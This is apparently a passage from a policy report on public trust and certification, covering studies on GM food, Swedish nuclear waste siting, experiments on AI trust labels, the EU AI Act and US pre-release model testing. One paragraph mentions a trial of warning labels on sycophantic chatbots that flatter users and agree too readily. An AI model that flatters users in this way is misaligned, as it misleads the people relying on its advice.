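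Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, concluded from three sets of data on the British public that trust reflects how acceptable people find GM food rather than causing them to accept it. General feeling accounted for much of the variation in perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability. Boecker and Nocella, in *A critical account of the relationship between institutional trust, risk perception*, reached a similar conclusion from consumer surveys in Italy and Germany. Boecker (2008), in *A differentiated account of the role of trust in consumers' acceptance*, interviewed 60 Germans and found that trust played only a small part in how they judged the consequences of GM food. Those likely to accept GM food mentioned trust less often.

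This evidence can't rule out that trust causes acceptance. If trust in a regulator directly improves a person's overall attitude, and that attitude then makes the food seem safer, links of 0.6 produce exactly the same correlations as before, including the zero. Surveys of this kind can therefore show that trust doesn't work mainly by changing perceived risk, but they can't show whether trust or acceptance came first. People may also form their trust, risk perceptions and acceptance at the same time, and Rousselière and Rousselière (2009) analysed Eurobarometer data from 2005 with a statistical model that allows for this.

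The main replies come from Michael Siegrist's group, in whose model trust shapes perceived risks and benefits. Visschers and Siegrist (2013) tested that model on 790 Swiss people surveyed five months before the Fukushima accident and again directly after it. Trust was strongly related to perceived risks and benefits both times, and people's trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust afterwards. But the researchers assumed the direction of cause when they built the model, so a good fit doesn't confirm that trust is the cause. Siegrist has since called for more experiments.

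In the experiments described earlier, Anthony Fauci's endorsement raised acceptance of a vaccine by about 5 points among people randomly chosen to see it, so a credible source does have some causal effect. But *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden sharply lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal without significantly changing whether they believed its statement on climate change. Together these results are partial evidence that trust increases acceptance, but by much less than the correlation in surveys would imply. They also suggest that much of the remaining correlation arises because acceptance increases trust.

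Prior attitudes also shape how people react to news about a regulator. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's 2004 survey, people with clear views on GM food interpreted good and bad events to suit those views. Undecided people gave more weight to the bad ones. An agency's good conduct is therefore most likely to influence people who haven't made up their minds, but a scandal would influence them more.

### A nuclear waste store in Sweden

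When Sweden was looking for a place to bury spent nuclear fuel, the local municipality could refuse. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), which the nuclear operators own, needed a municipality's agreement as well as a government licence. The government can legally override a municipal veto in exceptional circumstances, but it has never done so for this project.

SKB first looked for volunteers in the north. Storuman voted no in a 1995 referendum, with 71% against, and Malå did the same in 1997, with 54% against. The company left both places and concentrated on municipalities that already had nuclear facilities. Östhammar and Oskarshamn agreed to test drilling, and in 2009 SKB chose a site at Forsmark in Östhammar, mainly for its dry, solid rock.

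By 2009, SKB's polls showed roughly three quarters of Östhammar's residents in favour of the nuclear waste repository. Sweden's Radiation Safety Authority did not recommend approval until January 2018, and on the same day a court asked for more evidence that the copper canisters would resist corrosion. The municipal council voted yes by 38 to 7 in October 2020, and the government gave permission in January 2022. The regulator's recommendation can't have created the support recorded in 2009, although residents had lived beside a reactor under state supervision for decades and may have expected a favourable verdict.

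The veto doesn't fully explain the support either, because Storuman and Malå had the same power and used it. It mainly steered SKB away from unwilling places and towards willing ones, so much of the acceptance in Östhammar already existed. But the veto also answered the objection about consent, which a safety finding doesn't address, and gave the municipality bargaining power. State-managed funds paid for Östhammar to hire its own experts, and SKB and its owners agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two finalists, with three quarters going to Oskarshamn, which was not selected.

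The United States, by contrast, tried to build a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain over Nevada's objection. The state vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto within months. In 2015 the regulator's staff finished a review that found the design met the requirements for safety after closure. By then the Obama administration had stopped the project, after years of opposition from Nevada, and the store has never opened. Nevada had no nuclear power plants, so it was harder to persuade than Östhammar, but the favourable safety review did not revive the project.

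## Experiments on AI certificates and labels

Certificates for AI systems are too new to have a long record of polls or votes. Researchers have instead asked people to imagine an AI system, told some of them that it has a certificate, and compared how much the two groups trust it or want to use it. Most of these experiments measure attitudes and intentions, and hardly any measure behaviour.

### A Swiss label, before and after

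The first evidence came from Switzerland. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the population in age and gender. They used a real label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. To earn it, a digital service must pass an audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

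Each respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or lending) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had earned the label.

| Average rating | Without the label | With the label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
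| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

The rises are between 0.18 and 0.30 standard deviations of the original answers. The paper gives 0.27 to 0.51 because the researchers divided by the spread of the changes, which is smaller. Even the lower figures are probably too high, because the study had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing the label. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked respondents whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Seventy-one percent said yes, and having just said so, they were likely to give a higher rating the second time. The label's owner also paid a small part of the survey's cost.

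Several interviewees wanted to know how often the AI was right, which the label did not cover, and some feared that a label without accuracy figures would lead to "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 interviewees roughly understood what the security criteria covered, but only two understood what "fair user interaction" meant. In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

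### Three experiments with a comparison group

A better design compares people who see a label with people who never do. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) used this design three times. In the first two experiments, participants imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some also saw an invented label for "trustworthy AI" with a short explanation. Everyone then rated the system's competence (cognitive trust), its goodwill and integrity (affective trust), and their intention to use such systems, each from 1 to 7. The second experiment added a more detailed label listing seven requirements drawn up by a European Commission expert group.

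For the third experiment, the researchers recruited a British sample to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Half of the participants considered MyJob and the other half MyMusic, which recommends songs. Only the detailed label appeared this time. The differences between people who saw a label and people who did not were:

| Experiment | People | Intention to use | Cognitive trust | Affective trust |
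|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | 128 | +1.10 | +0.95 | +0.84 |
| Second, simple label | 232 in three groups | +2.21 | +2.06 | +1.53 |
| Second, detailed label | (same 232) | +2.46 | +2.63 | +1.97 |
| Third, detailed label | 846 | +0.64 | +0.79 | +0.94 |

The last row shows simple differences between averages; for intention, the averages were 4.04 and 3.40. The researchers report an effect of 0.55 on intention, but in their statistical model that figure applies to the music system. The same model gives 0.72 for hiring, and the difference could be due to chance. The Swiss respondents, by contrast, reacted more strongly to the label when the stakes were high.

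The second experiment's results are too large to take at face value. The effect of the simple label on intention was about 2.5 standard deviations, so the average person who saw it was keener on MyJob than 99% of those who did not. Both experiments used the same scenario, label and recruitment method, yet the effect doubled in the second, and the gap between the two estimates is nearly four times its standard error. Most participants in both experiments lived in Germany, and their average age was 28. The researchers recruited them through social media and direct messages, and some may have known the researchers or guessed what they hoped to find.

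The third experiment deserves the most weight. Its effect on intention is about 0.43 standard deviations, more than three times the pooled effect of a consensus message on belief. Assuming intention scores follow a bell curve, the label raised the share of people above the midpoint of the scale from about 34% to 51%.

However, participants saw the label with text explaining that a specialised foundation had awarded it after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria proposed by the European Commission's expert group. Someone who notices a small symbol on a website learns none of this. The researchers did not check whether participants had noticed the label, and they acknowledge that its novelty may also have affected the results.

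They also report that trust accounts for the label's whole effect on intention. That conclusion has the same weakness as mediation analyses of consensus messages, because people rated their trust and intention minutes apart and a general liking for the system could have raised both.

The rise in affective trust is also a concern, because a panel that checks software against criteria can't establish that the software cares about anyone. One of the statements used to measure affective trust was "MyJob cares about my well-being". In the first two experiments, the label raised cognitive trust (belief that the system was competent) more than affective trust (belief that it meant well), though the difference was significant only in the second. In the third, it raised both by about the same amount.

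### What a label does to systems without one

In the third experiment, unlike the first two, the researchers told every participant that some AI systems have a certificate, and said that each unlabelled system "has not received a certification label". They wanted both groups to be equally aware that such labels exist, so that only the system's own status would differ. The experiment therefore compared a system that had the certificate with one explicitly described as lacking it, whereas in the first two, people without a label read only about the system.

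The selective board's approval raises a listener's belief that a product is safe by 28 points, but if the board assesses half the market, a missing label also lowers that belief by 11 points. The gap between a labelled and an unlabelled product is then 39 points. The effect of 0.64 in the third experiment is therefore probably an overestimate of what a label adds to a system whose certification nobody has mentioned. The conjoint experiment on Covid-19 vaccines had the same problem because it had no neutral group.

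Each participant in the third experiment also rated a second system that had no label, either a university admissions tool or a recommender of television series. Some of them had a labelled system to compare it with, and they gave the unlabelled one lower ratings:

| Rating of the unlabelled system (1 to 7) | Other system also unlabelled | Other system labelled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 4.21 | 3.92 | −0.30 |
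| Intention to use | 3.32 | 3.03 | −0.29 |
| Affective trust | 3.66 | 3.53 | −0.13 (not significant) |

The unlabelled system's loss in intention is nearly half as large as the labelled system's gain. Assuming a bell curve, the share of people above the midpoint for the unlabelled system falls from about 32% to 24%.

Both groups knew that the unlabelled system had no certificate and that other systems did, so reasoning from the missing label should have lowered their ratings equally. The extra drop could be a contrast effect, in which an ordinary system looks worse beside a better one. It could also come from the explanation of the label, since only the people who saw a labelled system read about the expert panel. A contrast effect would matter mostly where people compare products side by side, but if the explanation caused the drop, uncertified products could be rated lower everywhere as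 the public learned what the label meant.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. De Almeida and colleagues randomised the order of the two systems but do not make clear whether the labelled one always came first. If half the participants rated the unlabelled system before seeing any label, the drop among the others could be up to twice as large as the table shows.

### Certificates that made little difference

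People risk nothing by giving a high trust rating, so Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, also asked how much money people would hand over, although the money was imaginary. They told 520 participants in Germany to suppose they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. Some participants were offered a robo-adviser called FinBot, with no information about its quality. Others were offered FinBot with either a certificate from TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know from car safety checks, or a mathematical proof that it would respect clients' preferences (formal verification). The rest were offered a certified human adviser.

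| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average invested | Median invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,700 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,500 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, mathematically proved | 3.04 | €56,000 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,700 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three versions of FinBot. The paper's full title raises the possibility that formal verification is "decisive for investment behavior", but the evidence for that is the higher median in the third row. Participants mostly entered round numbers, such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can shift the median by thousands of euros.

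The experiment could have missed a modest effect on the money. The certificate could plausibly have led to anything from a loss of €4,800 to a gain of €10,400 (a third of a standard deviation). The results on trust are much harder to reconcile with the British ones. Given the margin of error, the TÜV certificate could have raised trust by at most 0.13 standard deviations, whereas the label in the British experiment raised it by 0.7 to 0.8.

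The wording may explain much of this difference. Participants who read about the TÜV certificate also read that it did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. The text accompanying the label in the British experiment had no such warning. If the warning is the reason, a label that states its limits may do little to raise trust. Researchers could test this by showing the same label with and without the warning. The German participants also answered FinBot's questions about their finances and looked over a proposed portfolio, so they may have given the certificate less attention, as customers might in a real bank.

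Information about results affected people far more. At the end, Tausch and colleagues told half of the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. The two groups' trust then differed by 1.25 standard deviations, even though everyone read that market conditions were partly responsible. A certificate may therefore matter mainly before people have used a system.

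The one effect of the checks on FinBot was that people felt they had a clearer idea of how it worked when they read about a mathematical proof than when they read nothing about quality (3.30 against 2.95 on a five-point scale). But they had learned how somebody checked the system, not how it chooses investments.

Tausch and colleagues report that an earlier 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, including one of the FinBot researchers, found that AI certification labels did not raise trust. Wischnewski and colleagues suggested that a label helps a system that people distrust but adds nothing once they trust it enough. This fits the Swiss survey, in which willingness to use AI rose from 36 to 64 points for hiring but only from 75 to 80 for price comparison. It fits the British experiment much less well, since the label did about as much for the song recommender as for the hiring system.

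A 2026 trial with 2,610 participants tested warning labels on sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them too readily. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbots but not how much the chatbots influenced them. The result may not carry over to certificates, which are the opposite of warnings. But it shows that a label can appear to work in an experiment that measures only ratings, even when people's decisions have not changed. It also suggests that withdrawing a certificate might lower a system's ratings while its users keep following its advice.

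### Whom people want as the certifier

The British government commissioned Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) to learn how to talk to the public about AI assurance, the checks that show whether an AI system is trustworthy. The 35 participants each attended two focus groups. They cared more about who issued a certificate than about how the assessment worked, and wanted the issuer to have technical expertise and no profit to make from AI. They most disliked the phrase "an AI product developed by a certified AI company", because they assumed the developers would be checking themselves. Many thought "formal verification" was jargon, which may be another reason the proof did so little for FinBot.

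These participants liked certificates as a shortcut, comparing them to the British Lion mark on eggs. For a self-driving car, though, many said a certificate would not be enough and they wanted to see other people using the cars first. The study had only 35 participants, so it shows what reasons people give but not how common each one is.

Two larger studies measured the preference for independent certifiers. Blösser and Weihrauch (2023), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, recruited 404 people in Britain and asked each how much they approved of one type of certifier for eight uses of AI. The Swiss survey included an open question about who should award a label.

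| Certifier | Approval in Britain (1 to 7) | Share of Swiss answers |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 | 48.7% |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 | 37.4% |
| Commercial company | 4.19 (independent assessor) | 5.3% (any company) |
| The AI's own developer | 4.17 (declares that it meets a standard) | not counted separately |

Companies look almost unacceptable in the Swiss answers, but British participants rated them only 0.6 points below the government. The two results are compatible because people can have a clear favourite and still tolerate the alternatives. British participants rated the government above the commercial options for health and safety but not for finance or social services, and its lead over non-governmental organisations could be due to chance. Some focus group participants doubted that the government was competent to certify AI.

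The near-tie in the last two rows is surprising, since a commercial assessor at least adds a second check. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that participants did not fully understand the difference. All participants had also read that the certifier would test against the same international standards, which may have made its identity seem less important. Or they may have thought that an assessor paid by the developer is hardly more independent than the developer. In any case, participants rated certifiers, not certified systems. None of these studies put the same label on the same system under different certifiers' names, as a source-cue experiment would.

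*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) compares the effect of outside standards with that of a company's other qualities. In a conjoint-like experiment, 600 people in Singapore rated imaginary AI companies with varying features. A company that followed national industry standards scored 0.47 points higher than one that followed only its own, and international standards added 0.62. Full explanations of how the technology works added 1.82 over no explanations, and foreseeing the technology's benefits to society and acting on customers' feedback added 1.52 over doing neither. Skill at complex tasks added only 0.14.

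The researchers left certification out of the design, and moving from no explanation to a full one is a bigger step than moving from internal to international standards, so these figures don't show that openness is three times as valuable as certification. The tiny effect of skill seems to contradict the Swiss interviewees who wanted accuracy figures and the German investors who lost trust after a loss. Prissé and colleagues think participants assumed the technology would work well enough for them. If so, people will hardly ask about performance until a system fails.

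### What nobody has tested

Participants in the certificate experiments judged imaginary systems that each did one job, such as sorting job applications or choosing songs. None judged a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, which the same person might use for both legal and medical questions. It is much less clear what a certificate for such a model would cover, so people could more easily misinterpret it.

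None of the experiments used an established AI label. De Almeida and colleagues invented theirs, Scharowski and colleagues used one designed for digital services in general, and the robo-adviser experiment used the name of a real TÜV laboratory that was not yet certifying AI systems. An established label could be more persuasive because people recognise it, or less persuasive because they have stopped noticing it.

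All of these experiments on certificates also took place in a single sitting, and the researchers did not measure whether participants went on to use a system or risked their own money on its advice. Tausch and colleagues plan a version of their experiment in which participants have something to gain or lose. Nobody has tested what happens when a certifier withdraws a label or a critic disputes it, although both kinds of event have shifted opinion sharply on vaccines.

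The most important gap is that the label experiments did not test whether people's trust matched the system's accuracy. People had no way of knowing how good the system was, so more trust was neither right nor wrong. Suppose a person answers 75% of questions correctly alone, and follows an AI's advice on 40% of them without a label and 60% with one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the label raises the person's score from 81% to 84%. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the label lowers the score from 69% to 66%. Researchers could run this experiment with working systems of known accuracy and count how often a label leads people to accept a wrong answer.

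## What the evidence implies for AI safety certification

An AI certificate can fail because nobody trusts it, or because it leads people to trust a bad system. Research on vaccines, GM food, nuclear power and fluoridation mostly examines whether people are persuaded, because regulators had usually already satisfied most experts that these technologies were safe. Regulators have not done this for the most capable AI models, and existing certification schemes check much less than the word "certified" suggests.

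### What exists in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest scheme. Before selling an AI system for a high-risk purpose, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, a company will have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. For most high-risk uses, the company assesses itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the main exceptions. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor (a "notified body") unless they fully apply official standards. AI inside products that already need safety checks goes through those products' existing procedures. Amendments in 2026 changed parts of the article.

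In a self-assessment, the company checks its own quality management system, technical documents and design process (*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The product then carries a CE mark, the EU's general sign of conformity. If a notified body took part, a number follows the mark, but few buyers will know what it means.

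In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated by its research service in October 2026). One reason was that European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

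General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different rules and get no certificate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Makers can follow the EU's Code of Practice, but this does not create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act.

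The United States tests AI models before release, though participation is nominally voluntary. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to attack computer systems. Developers of the most capable models can give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

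Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model to selected partners until officials agreed to a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and often criticises Trump, but its account of what happened does not depend on its politics.

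Companies can also seek certificates from private assessors. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how they monitor systems in use. Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies that a developer had permission to use its training data. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have allowed private bodies to certify models under state supervision and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would introduce independent audits of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*.

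| Scheme | Who checks | What the checker vouches for | What a buyer might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU assessment, most high-risk uses | The maker | The system meets the Act's requirements | An outsider tested it |
| EU assessment with a notified body | An outside assessor | The maker's quality management and documents meet the requirements | The system makes no serious mistakes |
| US pre-release testing | Federal agencies | Nothing in public | The government considers the model safe |
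| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An auditor whom the organisation pays | The organisation manages AI in the prescribed way | Its models are safe |
| Fairly Trained certificate | A non-profit | The developer had permission for its training data | The model is accurate |

### Whether more acceptance is the right aim

Officials often treat public acceptance as a goal in itself. The European Commission's *AI Act* presents the law as a way to let Europeans trust AI and to increase its use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argues that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

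The best argument for this aim is that refusing a good technology does harm. A patient who ignores an accurate diagnostic tool may die, just as an unvaccinated person may. Distrust is also widespread. In a survey for the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), people were asked how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, such as better services, lower costs and fair treatment. On average across member countries, 35% were confident of none of them.

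The alternative aim is calibrated trust. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* uses the similar term "justified trust", meaning trust that is well-founded and demonstrable. On this view, certification succeeds only if it also lowers trust in unsafe systems.

The two aims can favour different certifiers. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, 400 of them safe, and that without certificates a person would use 40% of each kind. Once certificates exist, the person uses 60% of certified systems and 20% of the rest. The selective board from the earlier calculations approves 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, while the rubber-stamp board approves 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones.

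| Systems the person uses | No certificates | Selective board | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 160 | 232 | 232 |
| Unsafe | 240 | 192 | 336 |
| Total | 400 | 424 | 568 |

The rubber stamp increased the use of unsafe systems by 40%, while the selective board reduced it by 20%. Measured only by acceptance, the rubber stamp would seem to work seven times as well, because it added 168 uses and the selective board added 24. The calculation assumes that people respond to both certificates alike. They would eventually trust the lax one less if they noticed its failures, but a rejected job applicant can rarely tell that the software made a mistake.

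The main objection to calibrated trust as a goal is that nobody can measure it without knowing which systems are safe. This is true of a new frontier model, but for narrower systems a certifier could later compare how often certified and uncertified products caused serious incidents, and publish the result. Calibrating trust would also increase it if people distrust AI more than it deserves, though experts disagree about whether they do.

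### Where AI differs from the older technologies

Experts agree much less about AI than about GM food. In Pew Research Center's survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so an honest consensus message would have to report a bare majority. That could backfire with people who had expected more agreement. The experts were still far more optimistic than the public, with 47% more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect.

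AI researchers disagree even more sharply about the worst outcomes. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A regulator would be unlikely to approve a vaccine if that many immunologists had similar fears about it. But the researchers were asked about future systems, so the survey is little help in judging whether a program that sorts job applications today treats women fairly.

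Experts and the public agree much more about oversight. In Pew's surveys, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support for regulation in each. When people chose between hypothetical regulatory proposals, they were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety ahead of innovation.

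AI models also change after an assessor has examined them. A vaccine's formula stays the same after approval, but a company may update an AI system every month. If each update has a probability *q* of breaking something the assessor checked, the chance that the finding still holds after *n* updates is

$$P(\text{still valid}) = (1-q)^n$$

If a system is updated monthly and each update has a 2% chance of invalidating the finding, the finding has a 78% chance of still holding after a year and a 38% chance after four years. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate for a biometric system can remain valid for up to four years. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which should catch large changes but may miss several small ones that add up. It also exempts changes that the maker of a self-learning system planned and documented in advance.

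The companies that make AI models are also among the leading experts on them. Drug companies run trials of their own vaccines too, but their regulators have large staffs to examine the data, while AI regulators depend much more on what companies tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the most demanding duties for frontier models rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to develop the means to check them. A company's assurance that its model is safe carries little information, because the company would probably say so even if it weren't. A warning from the company about its own model is more informative.

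### A public dis-endorsement

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

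In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which assesses a company's conduct and does not report a test of any product. An auditor can truthfully find that a company manages AI risk in the prescribed way while critics reasonably object to the risks it chooses to take. A customer who sees both judgments may think the experts contradict each other, although they answered different questions.

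Readers also cannot tell what share of experts 1,000 signatures represents. The petition by skeptical climate scientists had the same defect, and it still lowered Americans' estimates of scientific agreement. The AI statement's signers range from people who want AI development to slow down to people who want it to speed up, which makes it harder to dismiss them as one faction. But people with such different aims may have signed for different reasons, so their number is not strong evidence for any single criticism. Without a poll or an experiment comparing people who read the statement with people who did not, nobody can say whether it changed public opinion.

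### Publish refusals and state the scope

An approval from a board that approves nearly everything should hardly change anyone's beliefs about safety. The public can judge how selective a certifier is only if the certifier reports its refusals. The European Medicines Agency publishes its refusals of new medicines and the applications that companies withdraw. Withdrawals matter because a company that expects a refusal can withdraw before the decision.

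The American government has withheld details of how it tests AI models. It finalised its testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it is unclear which models the framework covers. Outsiders therefore can't know what share of the tested models officials have cleared.

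Some secrecy is justified, since criminals could learn from a detailed refusal what a model can do. Companies may also avoid a voluntary scheme that publicises failure. No experiment described here has shown that people trust a certifier more when they know its refusal rate, so the case for publishing the rate rests on the arithmetic. A rate would be informative for thousands of hiring tools, but it would be a poor statistic for a handful of frontier developers. For frontier models, it would be more useful to publish the reasons for each decision without the technical details.

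Certifiers should also state what they checked, especially for general-purpose models, whose certificates people could easily misread. A useful certificate would name the version, the date, the hazards the assessor tested and the important ones nobody tested. Partnership on AI holds that assurance matters most at the level of the whole system, because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

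Stating a certificate's limits will probably make it less persuasive. In the robo-adviser experiment, a certificate that came with a warning about its limits did not raise trust. A company paying for a certificate would count that as a failure. But if the aim is for people's trust to match the evidence, it may be the right response, because the check established little. A more serious problem is that most people will see the symbol and never read the explanation, so certifiers may need to print the scope on the label itself, such as "tested for cyber misuse only".

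### Independence from makers and politicians

People in Switzerland and Britain preferred a government or a non-profit to a company as the certifier of AI, but the evidence that independence increases acceptance is thin. Lundgren and Tallberg found only about a 3-point preference for government authority over self-regulation by technology firms. Respondents had no clear preference when the AI was used at work, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

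Independence affects an assessor's verdicts, even if it is expensive and the public hardly notices it. An assessor whose income depends on the developer has a reason to approve more unsafe systems, and in the calculation above those approvals account for the harm. But complete separation would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models, because they work for the companies that make them. A certifier can recruit former employees of those companies and require them to give up their shares, but it can't do without their expertise.

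Certifiers also need distance from politicians, since Donald Trump's endorsement of a vaccine in 2020 put off more people than it persuaded. Opinion on AI was less partisan in December 2025, when Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's position on the left–right scale did not affect their preferences about regulation. A partisan certifier could divide opinion on AI along political lines.

There are already signs that AI safety is becoming a political issue. Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", while the EU has backed an international body to monitor AI safety. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and voter surveys suggested that concern about AI and data centres was part of the reason. The government's AI testing centre, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* presents as industry's main contact for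 testing, got its current name after a September order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch (Commerce Department, *Super Intelligence*). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff now report informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about the centre's independence.

The vaccine results probably exaggerate the danger, because they come from the last month of a bitter election campaign. The CDC's name influenced members of both parties equally in 2021, so a government agency can keep the trust of both. No public certifier can be free of politics, because someone must appoint its head and pay its staff, but legislators can make interference harder by giving the head a fixed term and requiring the certifier to publish its reasons.

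### Plan for withdrawal

Withdrawing an endorsement tends to affect public acceptance more than granting it did. In Japan, uptake of the HPV vaccine had only partly recovered a decade after the government stopped actively recommending it. An AI certifier should therefore decide in advance what would cause it to withdraw a certificate, who will announce the withdrawal, what users should do, and how a company can earn the certificate back.

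The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show what happens without such a plan. The government acted with little warning. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that it was unclear why officials drew the line where they did. The private reports they relied on described abilities that older and freely available models already had. The models returned on 1 July, but users could not tell whether the company had fixed a danger or the government had changed its mind.

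A parent who loses confidence in a vaccine can decline it, but a hospital that relies on an AI system may be unable to stop using it overnight. Withdrawing an AI system's certificate could therefore cause disruption while changing few habits, at least at first. One could also object that few people will notice when a certificate's status changes, and that vaccine uptake in Japan fell partly because families stopped getting reminders. If so, withdrawal would be less dangerous to public confidence, but also less useful as a warning.

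Planning for withdrawals could also make certifiers too cautious. If they expect a withdrawal to destroy trust for a decade, they may leave a bad certificate in place. Intermediate steps would help, such as a temporary suspension with a date for the next decision. For general-purpose models, the EU can already request information, evaluate a model, remove it from the market or impose fines.

### Expect rival certifiers

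When experts disagree, as they have over vaccine advice and fluoridation, many people are unsure whom to follow. AI certifiers will probably disagree too, since the EU, the United States and private assessors use different tests for different purposes. For example, the EU could restrict a model that American officials had cleared.

Rivalry creates a quieter problem if developers can choose their certifier. Suppose three boards are each as selective as the one described above, and a developer applies to them in turn until one says yes. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one approves an unsafe system is

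$$1 - (1 - 0.30)^3 \approx 66\%$$

A person who is initially 40% sure that a system is safe should then be only about 50% sure after seeing a certificate, compared with 68% when there is a single board. The certificate loses most of its value as evidence even though no board has lowered its standards.

The AI Act partly guards against makers shopping around for a lenient certifier. Makers can choose any notified body, but they may not submit the same application to two at once, and notified bodies must tell one another about the certificates they refuse or withdraw. Private schemes have no equivalent, so a shared public register of applications would help.

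Supporters of competition between certifiers can argue that a single certifier might become lazy or fall under the industry's influence, and that disagreement between competent assessors is useful information. That is probably true for a hospital's technology department, but members of the public are more likely to conclude that nobody knows whether the system is safe. Rival certifiers can reduce the confusion by using the same names for the same hazards and explaining publicly why their verdicts differ.

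### Do not answer value objections with safety findings

Many objections to AI, like the objection to fluoridation as compulsory medication, are not about safety, so a safety certificate does not address them. People complain that companies trained models on their work without asking, that employers will replace them with AI, or that a data centre will change their town.

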